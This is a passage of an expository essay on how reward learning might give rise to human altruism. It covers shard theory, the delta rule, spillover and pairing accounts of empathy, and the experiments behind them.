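# How Reinforcement Might Produce Human Altruism: The Shard Theory Account, Its Rivals and Its Use for AI Training

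## Reinforcement, learned values and what counts as caring

People often want things to go well for others, including strangers, and some make real sacrifices to help them. The rewards built into the human brain from birth seem to be for much simpler things, such as the taste of sugar, warmth and the end of pain. How does a brain that starts with these rewards come to want things to go well for a stranger?

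Shard theory is one answer, set out in a series of essays in 2022 by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They argue that a human value is a set of learned influences on decisions, which they call a shard. The influences in a shard grew out of similar past rewards and switch on in particular circumstances. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting.

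Two other answers compete with theirs. One is that people learn to value their own comfort and then extend that value to similar experiences in others. The other is that evolved circuitry gives reward in direct response to other people's states or attitudes. All three answers depend on the same few ideas about learning.

### Reward and prediction error

In this literature, reward is a signal that strengthens or weakens the computations a learning system has just performed. The learner need not want this signal, and Turner says he does not know how reward relates to pleasure in the brain. A reinforcement event is a single occasion on which reward changes the learner.

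Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s showed that an animal needs more than closeness in time to link a cue to a reward. Early psychologists had assumed that closeness was enough. Kamin first taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although it came just before the outcome every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes it as the finding that established surprise as the main driver of learning. This surprise is called prediction error, and it equals the reward received minus the reward expected.

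The delta rule turns this into arithmetic. Chow, Don and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting continuous outcomes*, write it for cues and outcomes in general. With reward as the outcome it becomes:

Δwᵢ = α × (r − Σw)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, or how much reward the learner expects from that feature, and Δwᵢ is the change in that weight after one event. The learning rate α, usually between 0 and 1, sets how far one event can move the weight. The reward received is r, and the reward predicted is Σw, the sum of the weights of all the features active at the time. An event changes only the weights of those active features.

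Suppose a sip of juice counts as a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the sight of a juice pouch starts with a weight of 0. The first sip is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 and the weight rises to 0.5. The second sip brings an error of 0.5 and raises the weight to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. After enough sips, the weight barely changes, though the juice is as sweet as ever. If the pouch then turns out to be empty, the error is close to −1 and the weight drops by about half. The same rule produces blocking, as when a parent begins to hum before each drink once the pouch has a weight near 1. The pouch already predicts the juice, so the error is near 0 and the humming gains almost no weight.

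A child's representation of how another person feels can therefore gain weight only if it is active when a reward arrives, and only to the extent that other features have not already predicted that reward. Being rewarded in someone's company is not enough if the child isn't thinking about how that person feels.

The best-known evidence on how well the rule describes real brains comes from recordings in macaques that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a reward came exactly as predicted. Dudhabhate and Costa also describe a causal test in rats by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues, who stimulated dopamine neurons with light during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the second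 cue, which blocking normally prevents, as if the stimulation had supplied the missing surprise.

Later findings fit the standard model less well. Some dopamine neurons respond when a reward changes in kind but not in size, and dopamine also plays a part in learning without reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the model substantially or to abandon it, while *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, on the use of these ideas in autism therapy, takes the milder view that recent work has complicated the picture without overturning it. The delta rule also simplifies human learning. In four experiments, Chow and colleagues found that a model which learned the whole spread of outcomes fitted almost every participant better than one which learned a single average. These findings don't refute shard theory, which requires only some signal that strengthens the computations behind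 a success, but they are a reason not to rely on the claim that the brain's teaching signal is one simple number.

### Which computations get the credit

The delta rule works well when each event stands alone, but a baby may cry, crawl, grab and knock over a cup, with juice arriving somewhere in the middle. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of computational reinforcement learning, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. Feedback generally evaluates all of a learner's past behaviour, so a learning method has to identify which parts mattered. One solution, temporal difference learning, lets a rise in predicted reward reinforce behaviour before the reward itself arrives. Once the sight of the pouch predicts juice, finding the pouch produces a positive prediction error before the baby has tasted anything, and this strengthens the searching that led to it.

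Shard theorists have a cruder version in mind for infants. David Udell, who worked on the theory with Pope and Turner's group, guesses in *Shard Theory* (2022) that the brain strengthens every computation that ran during the last 30 seconds, except those that were already running just before. This rule makes many mistakes, such as strengthening random twitches along with useful reaching. Udell argues that the twitches don't go on to produce further rewards, so they fade or survive as tics, while anything that reliably helps to bring about reward keeps some influence on behaviour. The learner therefore ends up with many partial stand-ins for the thing that triggered the reward, rather than one clean goal.

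Udell acknowledges that this does not explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any punishment. A crude inborn rule has no way to improve like that. The gap matters for altruism because someone may realise ten years later that a joke humiliated a friend, and become kinder as a result. Such a change is hard to explain with any theory in which values change only through reinforcement events.

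### Three assumptions about the brain, and an inference

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, the outer part of the brain that holds most of what a person knows, learns its contents largely from scratch, though genes may still set its broad layout and how fast each region learns. Second, the brain learns by self-supervised prediction, which means that it predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. This needs no reward, and over time it builds a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what will happen next. Third, the brain also does reinforcement learning, and fairly simple inborn circuits supply the reward.

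Much of the theory depends on an inference Turner drew from the first assumption. If the cortex learns its concepts, then the concept "another person's happiness" does not exist at birth, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to hold it. Genes therefore have no known location to connect a circuit to. They can wire a response to sweetness because taste receptors sit in a predictable place. The nerve cells that leave the eye do too, and Turner accepts that there could be an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers reward. But he thinks genes cannot build a circuit that fires when a child *thinks about* someone else's happiness. He compares this to the problem facing an engineer who wants an artificial network to value trees but cannot tell, before training starts, where in the network the concept of a tree will form.

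A hardwired connection could reach the concept of a person if that concept settled in roughly the same spot in everyone's cortex. Turner objects that the cortex of people blind from birth develops a markedly different layout. A connection aimed at the usual spot should miss, leaving them without whatever concern for others depended on it. Since blind people do not seem to lack this concern, he concludes that no such connection is an important cause of it.

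This is a good argument against fixed locations but a weaker one against other mechanisms, since evolution may have found a way to recognise a concept by something other than its position. During 2022 Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at between 3 and 8 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent, a large concession on a central premise, after the discovery of gradient routing, a technique that steers parts of what an artificial network learns into chosen regions of it. *The heritability of human values* (2022) raises another objection, that people's values vary partly with their genes.

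Even if the inference holds, genes can still attach reward to sights and sounds that usually accompany another person's happiness, such as a laugh or a calm voice. Much of the disagreement among the three accounts is about how much a learner can learn from such crude signals.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who likes juice to explain how a shard forms. The baby first gets some juice more or less by luck. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the steps just before it, such as seeing the pouch within reach, grasping it and bringing it to the mouth. The same sequence is then more likely to run the next time the baby sees the pouch. At this stage the "juice shard" is little more than a reflex.

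On some days the pouch is out of view, and the baby finds it by turning round or crawling to where it was yesterday. These moves also end in reward, so they gain strength, and so does the habit of consulting the world model about where juice might be. Eventually the baby has a much more flexible shard, which responds to the thought of juice as well as the sight of it and favours whichever plan the world model predicts will end in drinking some. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for how strongly each shard pushes a decision one way or the other.

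Pope and Turner say that this shard aims at juice rather than reward. When the early rewards came, the active computations were about pouches, hands and places. The baby had no concept of reward, so there were no thoughts about reward to strengthen. The juice shard favours plans that lead to juice, so if the child later learns of a device that would trigger the reward circuit without any juice, the shard will not favour using it. Udell makes a similar point about heroin. Many people know that it would activate their reward circuitry more than almost anything else, but they avoid it because of what it would do to the other things they value.

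The argument shows that a learner shaped by reward *need not* pursue reward. It does not show that people never do, and Turner does not claim that it does. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this is going to feel great", the reward will strengthen that thought too. Turner guesses that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern has gone further, arguing that reward is the real target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The matter is less clear for human beings, who plan with a rich world model, than for a simple learner that only repeats what worked. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) finds the theory's emphasis on context close to what psychologists know about conditioning, but criticizes it for leaving out top-down influences, which may make the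 learning of values less local than the juice story suggests.

Whether reinforcement can produce altruism depends on what learned motives can aim at. If they always aim at reward, a kind act is only a means to reward, however much someone learns. But if they can aim at the things that happened to accompany reward, a motive may have a selfish-looking origin and still aim at another person's good. A shard could then be about a friend, just as the baby's is about juice.

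### What counts as caring

The word "altruism" covers at least three different things, and arguments about its origin often confuse them. Biologists use it for behaviour that lowers an animal's own reproductive success and raises another's. A worker bee that dies in stinging an intruder is altruistic in this sense, regardless of what, if anything, it thinks or feels. Prosocial behaviour is any action that benefits someone else, whatever the motive, so a shopkeeper who gives honest change to keep customers is behaving prosocially. Altruistic motivation means wanting another's good for its own sake. A mother who feeds her child may have a fully altruistic motive, but her behaviour is not altruistic by the biologist's definition, because the child carries her genes.

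Shard theory and its rivals have to explain altruistic motivation. Evidence that children help, or that their ancestors benefited from helping, bears on that motivation only indirectly.

Empathic simulation is different from concern. It means modelling another person's state with the machinery one uses for one's own, as when a man winces at the sight of someone else's hand caught in a door. It can serve any end, including a torturer's attempt to find out what will hurt most. Concern is about what a person wants for someone else, and it can exist where simulation is faint or absent, as when someone gives money to prevent a disease they have never had, in people they cannot picture. An account of how children learn to simulate other minds therefore doesn't explain how they come to care unless it also explains why simulated distress becomes a reason to help rather than a reason to look away.

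These accounts are hard to test because motives cannot be observed directly. In one kind of scene that psychologists stage for toddlers, an adult hanging up washing drops a peg and reaches for it without success. A child of eighteen months walks over, picks up the peg and hands it back.

Any of several motives could lead the child to bring the adult the peg. The child may want the adult to have it because the adult needs it, which would be altruistic motivation in a small way. But the child may want the smile that usually follows, or may find the adult's straining unpleasant and want it to stop. The child may also enjoy handing things to grown-ups as a game, or like to see an interrupted action finished, with no thought for the person.

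These motives lead to different behavior only when the circumstances change. A child who is after the smile should lose interest if the adult never looks up. One who wants the straining to stop could just as well leave the room, and one who wants the adult to be all right should be content if somebody else gets to the peg first. Knowing the child's past would not show which motive is at work either. Suppose that every peg the child returned had earned a delighted smile. The smile, the game, the finished action and the adult's relief would all have been present each time, and a crude rule for assigning credit would have strengthened whichever of them the child had in mind.

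## The shard account: from rewarding smiles to care for children

Pope and Turner, also writing in 2022, explain care for children in much the same way as the taste for juice, except that the reward comes from a child's smile instead of sugar.

### How a smile could lead to a motive

The account relies on two inborn features of the brain. A crude circuit below the cortex triggers reward when a person sees a smile, and an attentional bias draws people's gaze to things with relatively large eyes, usually babies and small children. Genes could plausibly build both, because neither depends on where in the cortex the concepts of a child and of happiness form.

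Suppose a man at a fair notices a lost young girl. He smiles at her, asks her name and walks around with her until she spots her parents, and she beams at him. The circuit responds with reward, and credit assignment strengthens the decisions that came before. Pope and Turner's examples are smiling at the child and helping her find her parents. The man becomes a little more likely to do both the next time he meets a child in trouble.

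The bias towards large eyes helps by keeping the girl in the man's thoughts. Reward strengthens only what is active at the time, so if he had been watching the rides instead, he would have learned something about rides. Pope made a similar point about infants in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He thinks babies probably look at face-like shapes more than at other things. This tendency affects what babies learn most about, and so which values they form, even though it is neither a reward nor a prediction.

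The man can't learn much about why the girl smiled from one meeting at a fair. Over the years he will meet other children, and most details of those meetings will vary, but the children who smile at him will usually be happy and safe. Pope and Turner therefore expect people to form separate influences toward making children happy and looking out for their safety, both within a larger child shard.

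Once these influences exist, the man can use his world model to predict which actions would leave a child happy or safe. The shard favours those actions even when nobody is going to smile at him, so he might fit a gate at the top of the stairs while his son is asleep. Pope says in the AXRP interview that values also affect which plans come to mind. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. Similarly, parents rarely have to reject the idea of shutting a crying baby in the garage, because they don't think of it.

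If this is right, reward caused the man's concern but is not what he is concerned about. Pope calls reward the chisel that shapes values.

### What Pope and Turner leave open

Pope and Turner use the smile detector to show how a crude reward could be enough to start the process. They introduce it with the word "perhaps" and don't present it as an established fact about the brain.

They also leave out imitation, culture and learned reinforcers, any of which could change the story substantially. A learned reinforcer is something that becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward. In Pope's example, a dog always hears a certain sound before it gets a treat, and eventually the sound becomes rewarding by itself. Babies often see a smiling face when someone feeds or cuddles them, so smiles might become rewarding in the same way, without any inborn detector. However, a learned reinforcer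 should fade when the reward behind it stops coming. Adults keep enjoying children's smiles even though the children don't feed them, which an inborn detector would explain more easily.

If children learn by imitation, a boy who has watched his mother comfort the baby knows how to do it before he has ever been rewarded for it. Reward would then only have to keep the habit going.

Turner's argument from people who are blind from birth also counts against a visual smile detector, which can't reward someone who has never seen a smile. In the AXRP interview, Pope says that blind people's moral values differ little from sighted people's, and he takes this as a sign that people can learn morality from varied experience. He may be right, but then other inborn rewards must replace the smile reward in blind people, perhaps rewards for laughter or a gentle touch. Shard theorists would need to explain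 why such different signals lead to roughly the same values.

### Rewarding the thought of another's feelings

Another version of the account gives a larger role to imagining what other people feel. It is a reconstruction that combines Pope and Turner's view of credit assignment with other writers' ideas about empathy. Pope and Turner did not set it out in 2022.

Suppose a three-year-old girl wants her baby brother to laugh. Last time she roared at him and he cried. This time she thinks about how he will feel, and plays peekaboo instead. He laughs, which triggers reward. Her prediction of his feelings was active just before the reward and helped cause it, so credit assignment strengthens both the prediction and the step from it to choosing a game. After many such episodes, she would think about other people's feelings more often, and those thoughts would more readily lead her to act. Eventually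 the thought that her brother is frightened might be enough to make her go to him.

This version explains why people spend so much time thinking about other people's minds. Anyone whose rewards depend on other people will get more reward by predicting them well.

It doesn't explain why the predictions should lead to kindness. A salesman who senses that a customer is worried about the price can mention monthly payments. His commission reinforces both noticing the worry and using it to close the sale. A bully who knows that a boy is ashamed of his stammer knows to mimic it in front of the class. The class's laughter reinforces both noticing the boy's shame and adding to it. In terms of the delta rule, the feature "this boy feels humiliated" was active when the reward arrived, so it gained positive weight. The girl, the salesman and the bully all learned by the same process, but only the girl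 learned anything like care.

Reinforced simulation therefore makes people better at reading others, but how they use the skill depends on what brought the reward. One could reply that the bully should feel some of the boy's shame himself. According to *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, people feel what others feel by default, whereas consciously understanding it is not automatic. If so, the bully's discomfort should count against the pleasure of the laughter. But then the discomfort restrains him, not the reinforced prediction. This is closer to the view in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that value learned from one's own experience spills over to similar experiences of others.

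Adding the smile detector back helps only partly. The salesman sees customers smile all day, so he should come to care about them, as some salesmen surely do. The bully's classmates smile even though the victim doesn't, so a detector that responds to any smile in view would reward the bully for amusing them. A shard theorist could reply that in a normal childhood most smiles come from the person the child is being kind to, and that cruelty develops in childhoods where they don't. Researchers could check this by recording who smiles at children, and when.

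### Nearby children and large numbers

Pope and Turner support their account with retrodictions, which are things the account implies that people already knew to be true. One is that people will go to great lengths for a child in front of them and do much less for a child they can't see. According to *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, people feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning right in front of them than one who is far away.

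A shard activates most strongly in situations like the ones it formed in. Most people were rewarded for helping children when they were face to face with the child, so seeing a drowning child should activate the child shard strongly. Merely knowing that a child is in danger should activate it less, and knowing that people are suffering somewhere should activate it least. Turner notices the same pattern in his friendships. He is more willing to make plans with friends when he is already with them.

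Pope and Turner explain people's weak response to numbers in the same way. Someone who would pay a certain amount to protect ten children usually won't pay a hundred times as much to protect a thousand. The amount may grow more like a logarithm, in which case going from 100 children to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. Pope and Turner think this happens because the shard grew out of meetings with one child at a time, not because people can't multiply. They think nothing in those meetings would have made the shard's influence grow in proportion to the number of children.

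They also count favouritism towards one's own group as a retrodiction, since most people's rewarding encounters are with family, friends and neighbours. Law et al. (2026) note that people still routinely put those who are socially close first, even though technology, economics and medicine now make it possible to save distant strangers' lives.

The view that values depend on circumstances also fits how people manage their future behaviour. In the AXRP interview, Pope discusses people who keep Oreos out of sight because they know they will want one if they see it. He argues that this makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one set of influences and thinking about one's health activates another, but not if each person gives biscuits and fitness a fixed value. A donor who sets up a monthly payment straight after watching a film about a famine may be doing something similar, because she knows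 she won't feel the same way next month.

All of these facts fit both shard theory and its rivals. Mengzi, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, wrote that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. According to *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern*, he held that people have a natural concern for those nearby, which they can extend to distant others. If concern is inborn and begins close to home, people will favour those nearby whatever their history of rewards. The same is true if people evolved in small groups where they helped their neighbours and distrusted outsiders, an explanation that Pope and Turner reject. The weak response to numbers is even less useful for choosing between theories. If people have to picture someone to feel concern, and can picture one child but not a thousand, they will respond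 weakly to numbers wherever the concern came from.

People with unusual histories would provide a better test. If face-to-face rewards cause the preference for those nearby, it should be weaker in someone who has spent years helping people, and being thanked, by telephone. An adult who has had little contact with young children should also be less moved by a drowning child. If the concern is inborn, these histories should matter much less. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner replied that the theory is best falsified through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. He said that people's histories vary so much that the theory doesn't rule out many values.

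Some people also care about beings they have never been rewarded for helping. Filan told Pope that he is vegan and sometimes passes over the meat on a menu for that reason, though he doesn't think meat tastes bad. Pope called this unusual and suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to apply moral principles to fish and other animals that look nothing like humans. This is plausible and close to Mengzi's idea of extending concern outwards. But a shard theorist can then explain neglect of distant strangers by a lack of past rewards, and concern for them by a preference for symmetry.

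### The sunflower example

Pope and Turner anticipate the complaint that their theory could explain anything. They argue that it rules some claims out, because every shard must have been formed by past rewards. Their example is an invented claim that people become timid around sunflowers. To explain it, a shard theorist would have to identify past rewards that strengthened timid behaviour when sunflowers were present. Pope and Turner can't think of any, so they conclude that no such shard exists and that the claim is false.

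This example is too easy. Everyone knows that sunflowers don't make people timid, so nobody has a reason to look hard for a history that would explain it. If a survey found that they did, someone would soon suggest one. Perhaps children mostly see sunflowers in other people's gardens, where adults tell them to keep quiet and not touch anything.

Romantic jealousy is a better test than the sunflowers because it is real and common. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce it, Turner said he didn't know, so jealousy gives better evidence that the theory can't explain everything. He then guessed that people might absorb it from their culture, or learn it from the pain of seeing a partner's attention stray. As the guess about culture shows, the original account omits enough that a shard theorist can appeal to culture whenever a history of rewards is hard to find.

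### Smile or welfare?

In Pope and Turner's story, the reward follows the child's smile, but the adult ends up caring about the child's happiness and safety. We can use the delta rule to check whether we should expect this.

Suppose an adult's plans can have two features, "the child will smile" and "the child will be well", and each feature has a weight that starts at 0. A smile brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. At first the two features always occur together. On the first occasion the adult expects no reward, so the error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.2. On the second, the adult expects a reward of 0.4, the sum of the two weights, so the error is 0.6 and each weight rises by 0.12. The weights stop rising when they add up to 1. Since they started equal and always changed by the same amount, each ends at 0.5, and the adult now gives as much weight to the child's welfare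 as to the smile.

Then the child's smiles and welfare stop occurring together. A child with a fever laughs at a cartoon, and the adult gets the full reward although the child isn't well. The adult expected 0.5 from the smile alone, so the error is 0.5 and the weight of the smile rises to 0.6. The next week the child is healthy but scowls while having his teeth brushed. The adult expected 0.5 and gets no reward, so the weight of welfare falls to 0.4. The table shows what happens if both kinds of occasion continue in equal numbers.

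| Occasions so far | Weight of "will smile" | Weight of "will be well" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One smile from a child who is well | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Then one smile without welfare and one case of welfare without a smile | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Five of each | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Ten of each | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With more such occasions the weights approach 1 and 0. Ordinary happy occasions don't reverse this, because the two weights still add up to 1 after each pair of separate occasions. They therefore predict the reward from a healthy, smiling child exactly, which leaves no error to learn from. This fits a general principle in *Social drives 1*, that a learned desire lasts only if it captures a real and persistent pattern in the rewards. Here the lasting pattern is that smiles bring reward, so an adult whose weights had reached 1 and 0 would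 be as content with a coached grin as with a healthy child.

Starting both weights at 0 also favors the welfare feature, because babies respond to smiles long before they have any idea of another person's welfare. If the smile already has a weight of 0.9 when that idea first appears, only 0.1 of the reward is still unexpected. The two features share that 0.1 equally, so the smile ends at 0.95 and welfare at 0.05, even if they always occur together. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found in rats.

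Most parents don't seem to end up caring only about the sight of a smile. They hold a screaming child still for a vaccination, and they get up at night to check on a sleeping baby. Pope observes that people wouldn't want brain surgery that left them convinced everything in the world was fine. But a parent who cared only about the sight of a smile should have no objection to surgery that produced that sight.

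A shard theorist could reply that the calculation is wrong about what the adult has in mind. A father searching a crowded beach for his daughter is thinking about where she might be and whether she is safe, not picturing her smile. When he finds her and she smiles, the thought of her safety is active and receives the credit, by the same logic as in the juice example.

The reply does explain how predicted welfare could gain weight and keep it. If predicted welfare is the only active feature, and a smile follows seven times out of ten, its weight settles at around 0.7 and stays there, because no thought of a smile is active to take over the credit.

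But people do think about smiles. Someone choosing a birthday present often imagines the child's face when she opens it, and with practice people get better at telling which presents a child will like. Once an adult can predict which kind acts will bring a smile, the expected smile predicts the reward completely, and the weights move towards 1 and 0 again. Oddly, people would then care less about others' welfare as they got better at predicting others' reactions, and experience would turn everyone into something like the salesman.

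The outcome also depends on the learning rule. If reward strengthened computations but the absence of an expected reward did nothing, welfare would keep all the weight it had gained. The recordings from macaques make this cruder rule less likely, because many dopamine neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and a brain would need that kind of signal to weaken a prediction.

Pope's remarks about rats suggest a different solution. In an experiment he describes in the AXRP interview, researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected a compound that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope and the researcher Steven Byrnes propose that an inborn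 circuit learns to predict the taste of salt from the rat's world model. This links the circuit to whatever the rat has learned about where to find salt, so the circuit can make those sources attractive when the body needs salt.

Pope thinks that genes could pick out an emotion in a similar way, by combining several crude signals. If people tend to be angry when they are hungry or in pain, the parts of the world model associated with hunger will include anger, among much else, and so will the parts associated with pain. The overlap will be more closely related to anger than either set is alone. The same method might pick out a child's happiness by using whatever is associated with smiles, laughter and a relaxed voice. An inborn reward could then respond to the thought that a child is well even when the child isn't smiling, so the person would keep giving weight to the child's welfare. But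 this reward would come from inborn circuitry that responds to thoughts about another person's state, rather than from a crude smile detector. Turner considered such circuitry very unlikely in 2022, and one of shard theory's rivals takes it as its starting point.

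## Spillover and pairing: care from one's own pains and pleasures

A girl learns from experience that hugs are good and falls are bad. If she uses much the same part of her brain to think about her brother's fall as she does to think about her own, his fall may seem bad to her too. This explanation of care would be simpler than one that needs a smile detector or a circuit that recognises thoughts about other people.

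Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, made this case in 2023 in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. Millidge argues that empathy arises by default from the way mammals learn, and that evolution then strengthened it in some situations and weakened it in others. Many other accounts assume that empathy evolved because it helped animals to cooperate.

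### How value could spill over

Millidge starts from a mismatch between the brain's inborn rewards, which carry very little information, and its world model, which can represent an enormous number of situations. Nobody can try out every situation, so the brain has to learn a *reward model*, which estimates the reward for any state of the world model. Planning requires estimates for situations that haven't happened yet, so the reward model must generalise from past experience. A child who has burned her hand on a stove, for example, needs to be able to predict that a bonfire would hurt without touching it.

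His other premise is that the world model can store an experience, such as being hurt, more efficiently by representing it once and combining it with a record of who is having it. Keeping unrelated entries for "I am hurt" and "she is hurt", and likewise for each other experience, would take at least twice the space and twice the data to learn. Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing, and Millidge thinks they are just this kind of shared representation. He expected artificial networks trained among other agents to develop them too, and *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports that simple networks can form shared representations of self and other.

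If "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" share much of their representation, and the reward model generalises smoothly, then some of the badness of the first will pass to the second. As a prediction of reward this is an error, since the other girl's injury doesn't hurt the child who sees it. But it leads a learner whose rewards are entirely selfish to dislike someone else's pain.

Millidge thinks the same error occurs in two systems. In the reward model, which relies on dopamine and the basal ganglia, the error produces a wish to relieve the other person's pain. The other system, centred on the amygdala, predicts bodily reactions such as flinching, and an error there makes a spectator's stomach tighten when a boxer takes a punch.

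Understanding other people is separate from caring about them. Any world model that predicts well will include other people's beliefs and feelings, because their behaviour is hard to predict otherwise. Millidge's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the exact value of any outcome. AIXI would understand human minds very well but use that understanding only to exploit them. It has no learned reward model, so it has nothing to over-generalise. The neuroscientist Claus Lamm made the compatible point at a National Academies workshop that empathy doesn't automatically motivate people to help.

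This separation gives the spillover account an advantage over the reinforced simulation in the last section. Reinforced simulation could explain the skill of a salesman or a bully but not the kindness of a friend, whereas spillover explains why another person's pain seems bad. The spillover account also suggests an unusual view of psychopathy. Millidge argues that psychopaths have a faulty reward model rather than lacking a capacity for empathy, which would also make it hard for them to learn from their own rewards and punishments. He says that they do have this difficulty, and that they often take pathological risks and show little emotion of any kind.

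### Does care follow similarity?

The more alike two people are, the more their experiences should overlap in the world model, and the more value should spill over. Millidge therefore predicts that empathy grows with similarity. He cites large studies in which people empathise more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with species closely related to humans. He also expects some empathy in nearly all mammals, since they share the same basic design. Rats, for instance, will refuse to press a lever for food if pressing it gives another rat a painful shock.

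The psychologist Daniel Batson describes a result that fits this prediction badly in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009). Participants rated their concern for Kayla, who was described to different groups as a student, a child, a dog or a puppy, on a scale from 1 to 7. The student received the least concern, averaging 4.25, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. If concern followed similarity, the student should have received the most and the animals the least.

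Batson takes this as evidence that concern for strangers extends the parental instinct. The puppy's score doesn't quite fit his view either, since a puppy seems more like a baby than a grown dog does. Millidge can accommodate the result because he accepts that parental care and hormones such as oxytocin build on the spillover. But the more he relies on these inborn additions, the less the spillover explains of what people feel.

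People also feel less for rivals and outsiders than similarity alone would suggest. Millidge describes brain recordings from adolescents who had grown up with the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Both Jewish Israelis and Arab Palestinians showed an early empathic response to members of either group. Higher-level brain activity then reduced the response to the other side and increased the response to their own. He concludes that empathy starts automatically and that people learn to suppress it, since genes can't specify in advance who will count as the enemy. The timing supports an automatic response, but it doesn't show whether that response came from spillover, an inborn reaction or some other kind of learning.

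Cameron Berg, who studied cognitive science at Yale, made selective sharing part of the process itself. In 2021 he suggested that an observer goes through three steps. Suppose a woman sees her flatmate open an empty fridge. She infers that he expected to find food, then that he is disappointed, and finally works out how much of his disappointment to share. She may feel quite a lot of it if they are good friends, but she will feel much less if he emptied the fridge himself last night.

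Berg thinks this process also lets people learn from what happens to others. A pupil who sees a classmate caught cheating becomes less inclined to cheat, though less so than if she had been caught herself. Such learning is a good reason for a brain to let some value pass between people. But the pupil has learned to protect herself, and she could learn that without caring what happens to her classmate.

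Berg's later essay, *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), proposes that researchers identify the computations behind human kindness and build refined versions of them into AI systems. He admits that it may be hard to take only the good parts, since a capacity to love one's neighbour may come with a capacity to hate the neighbour's killer. One reader objected that he was underrating the 30 to 50 years of dealing with other people that make an adult trustworthy. Berg replied that young children and chimpanzees help others without any such history, so experience must be tuning algorithms that were there from the start. If Millidge is right, however, human kindness may come from an ordinary reward model that generalises too far, with no specifically prosocial algorithm to find.

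### Learning by pairing

Psychologists explained empathy through learning long before anyone described it in terms of reward models. In their version, another person's feelings acquire value because they occur together with one's own. This pairing differs from spillover, which requires only that the two experiences resemble each other. Another person's cheerfulness would then become a learned reinforcer, as smiles do for a baby who sees them while being fed.

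Justin Aronfreed, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed this idea in the 1960s and tested it with a colleague, Paskal, on girls aged six to eight. An adult showed each girl a box with two levers. One lever sometimes gave out a sweet and the other sometimes turned on a red light. When the light came on, some girls saw the adult react with obvious delight and also got a hug. Others saw only the delight or got only the hug. The girls then worked the box themselves and could either try for sweets or turn on the light for the adult, who still looked pleased but no longer hugged them. Those who had experienced the hug and the delight together chose the light more often than the others.

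In a second experiment, girls heard an unpleasant noise while an adult beside them showed signs of suffering. The girls were later more likely to act when another child showed the same signs. Aronfreed and Paskal described both experiments in unpublished manuscripts, and most readers know them through Aronfreed's book *Conduct and Conscience* (1968). The experiments deserve less weight than published work that others could check in full.

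*Training Charity in Children* (1967) reports an experiment on the same question, with 160 girls from the first to the fourth grade and ten training programmes. The girls gave up sweets when they both had a warm relationship with the experimenter and heard her say how pleased she was by their sacrifice. Neither warmth nor expressions of pleasure alone worked better than no training. Pairing predicts this pattern, because an adult's joy should gain value for a child only if the child sees it alongside something pleasant. The girls' later, anonymous donations also depended strongly on their training, which is harder to explain if they simply wanted to please someone they liked.

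Zhang and Hackel ran a modern test in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*. In four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, they linked the money participants received to a character's feelings. They tested whether people could associate reward with the character's happiness itself, an abstract state, and not just with a cue such as a smile. Participants who gained when the character was happy came to feel more empathy for the character, including in new situations. According to USC Dornsife, the researchers' university, the effect continued after the rewards stopped. Participants also chose gifts that the character liked, even when they had to give something up to do so.

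This is better evidence for pairing than the older experiments. It also bears on a problem from the last section, because adults who learn that another person's happiness predicts reward can attach value to the happiness itself, however it is expressed. But these participants already had decades of social experience. The experiments show that pairing can adjust how much an adult cares about someone, but they don't show whether it could create care in a child who had none.

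Martin Hoffman, a developmental psychologist, thought that empathy had several sources. He described five "modes" of empathic arousal, meaning ways in which one person's distress can produce distress in another:

- Mimicry, in which a person copies someone's expression or posture and begins to feel the emotion that goes with it.
- Conditioning, as when a tense mother stiffens while holding her baby. The baby becomes distressed, and the mother's worried face later has the same effect by itself.
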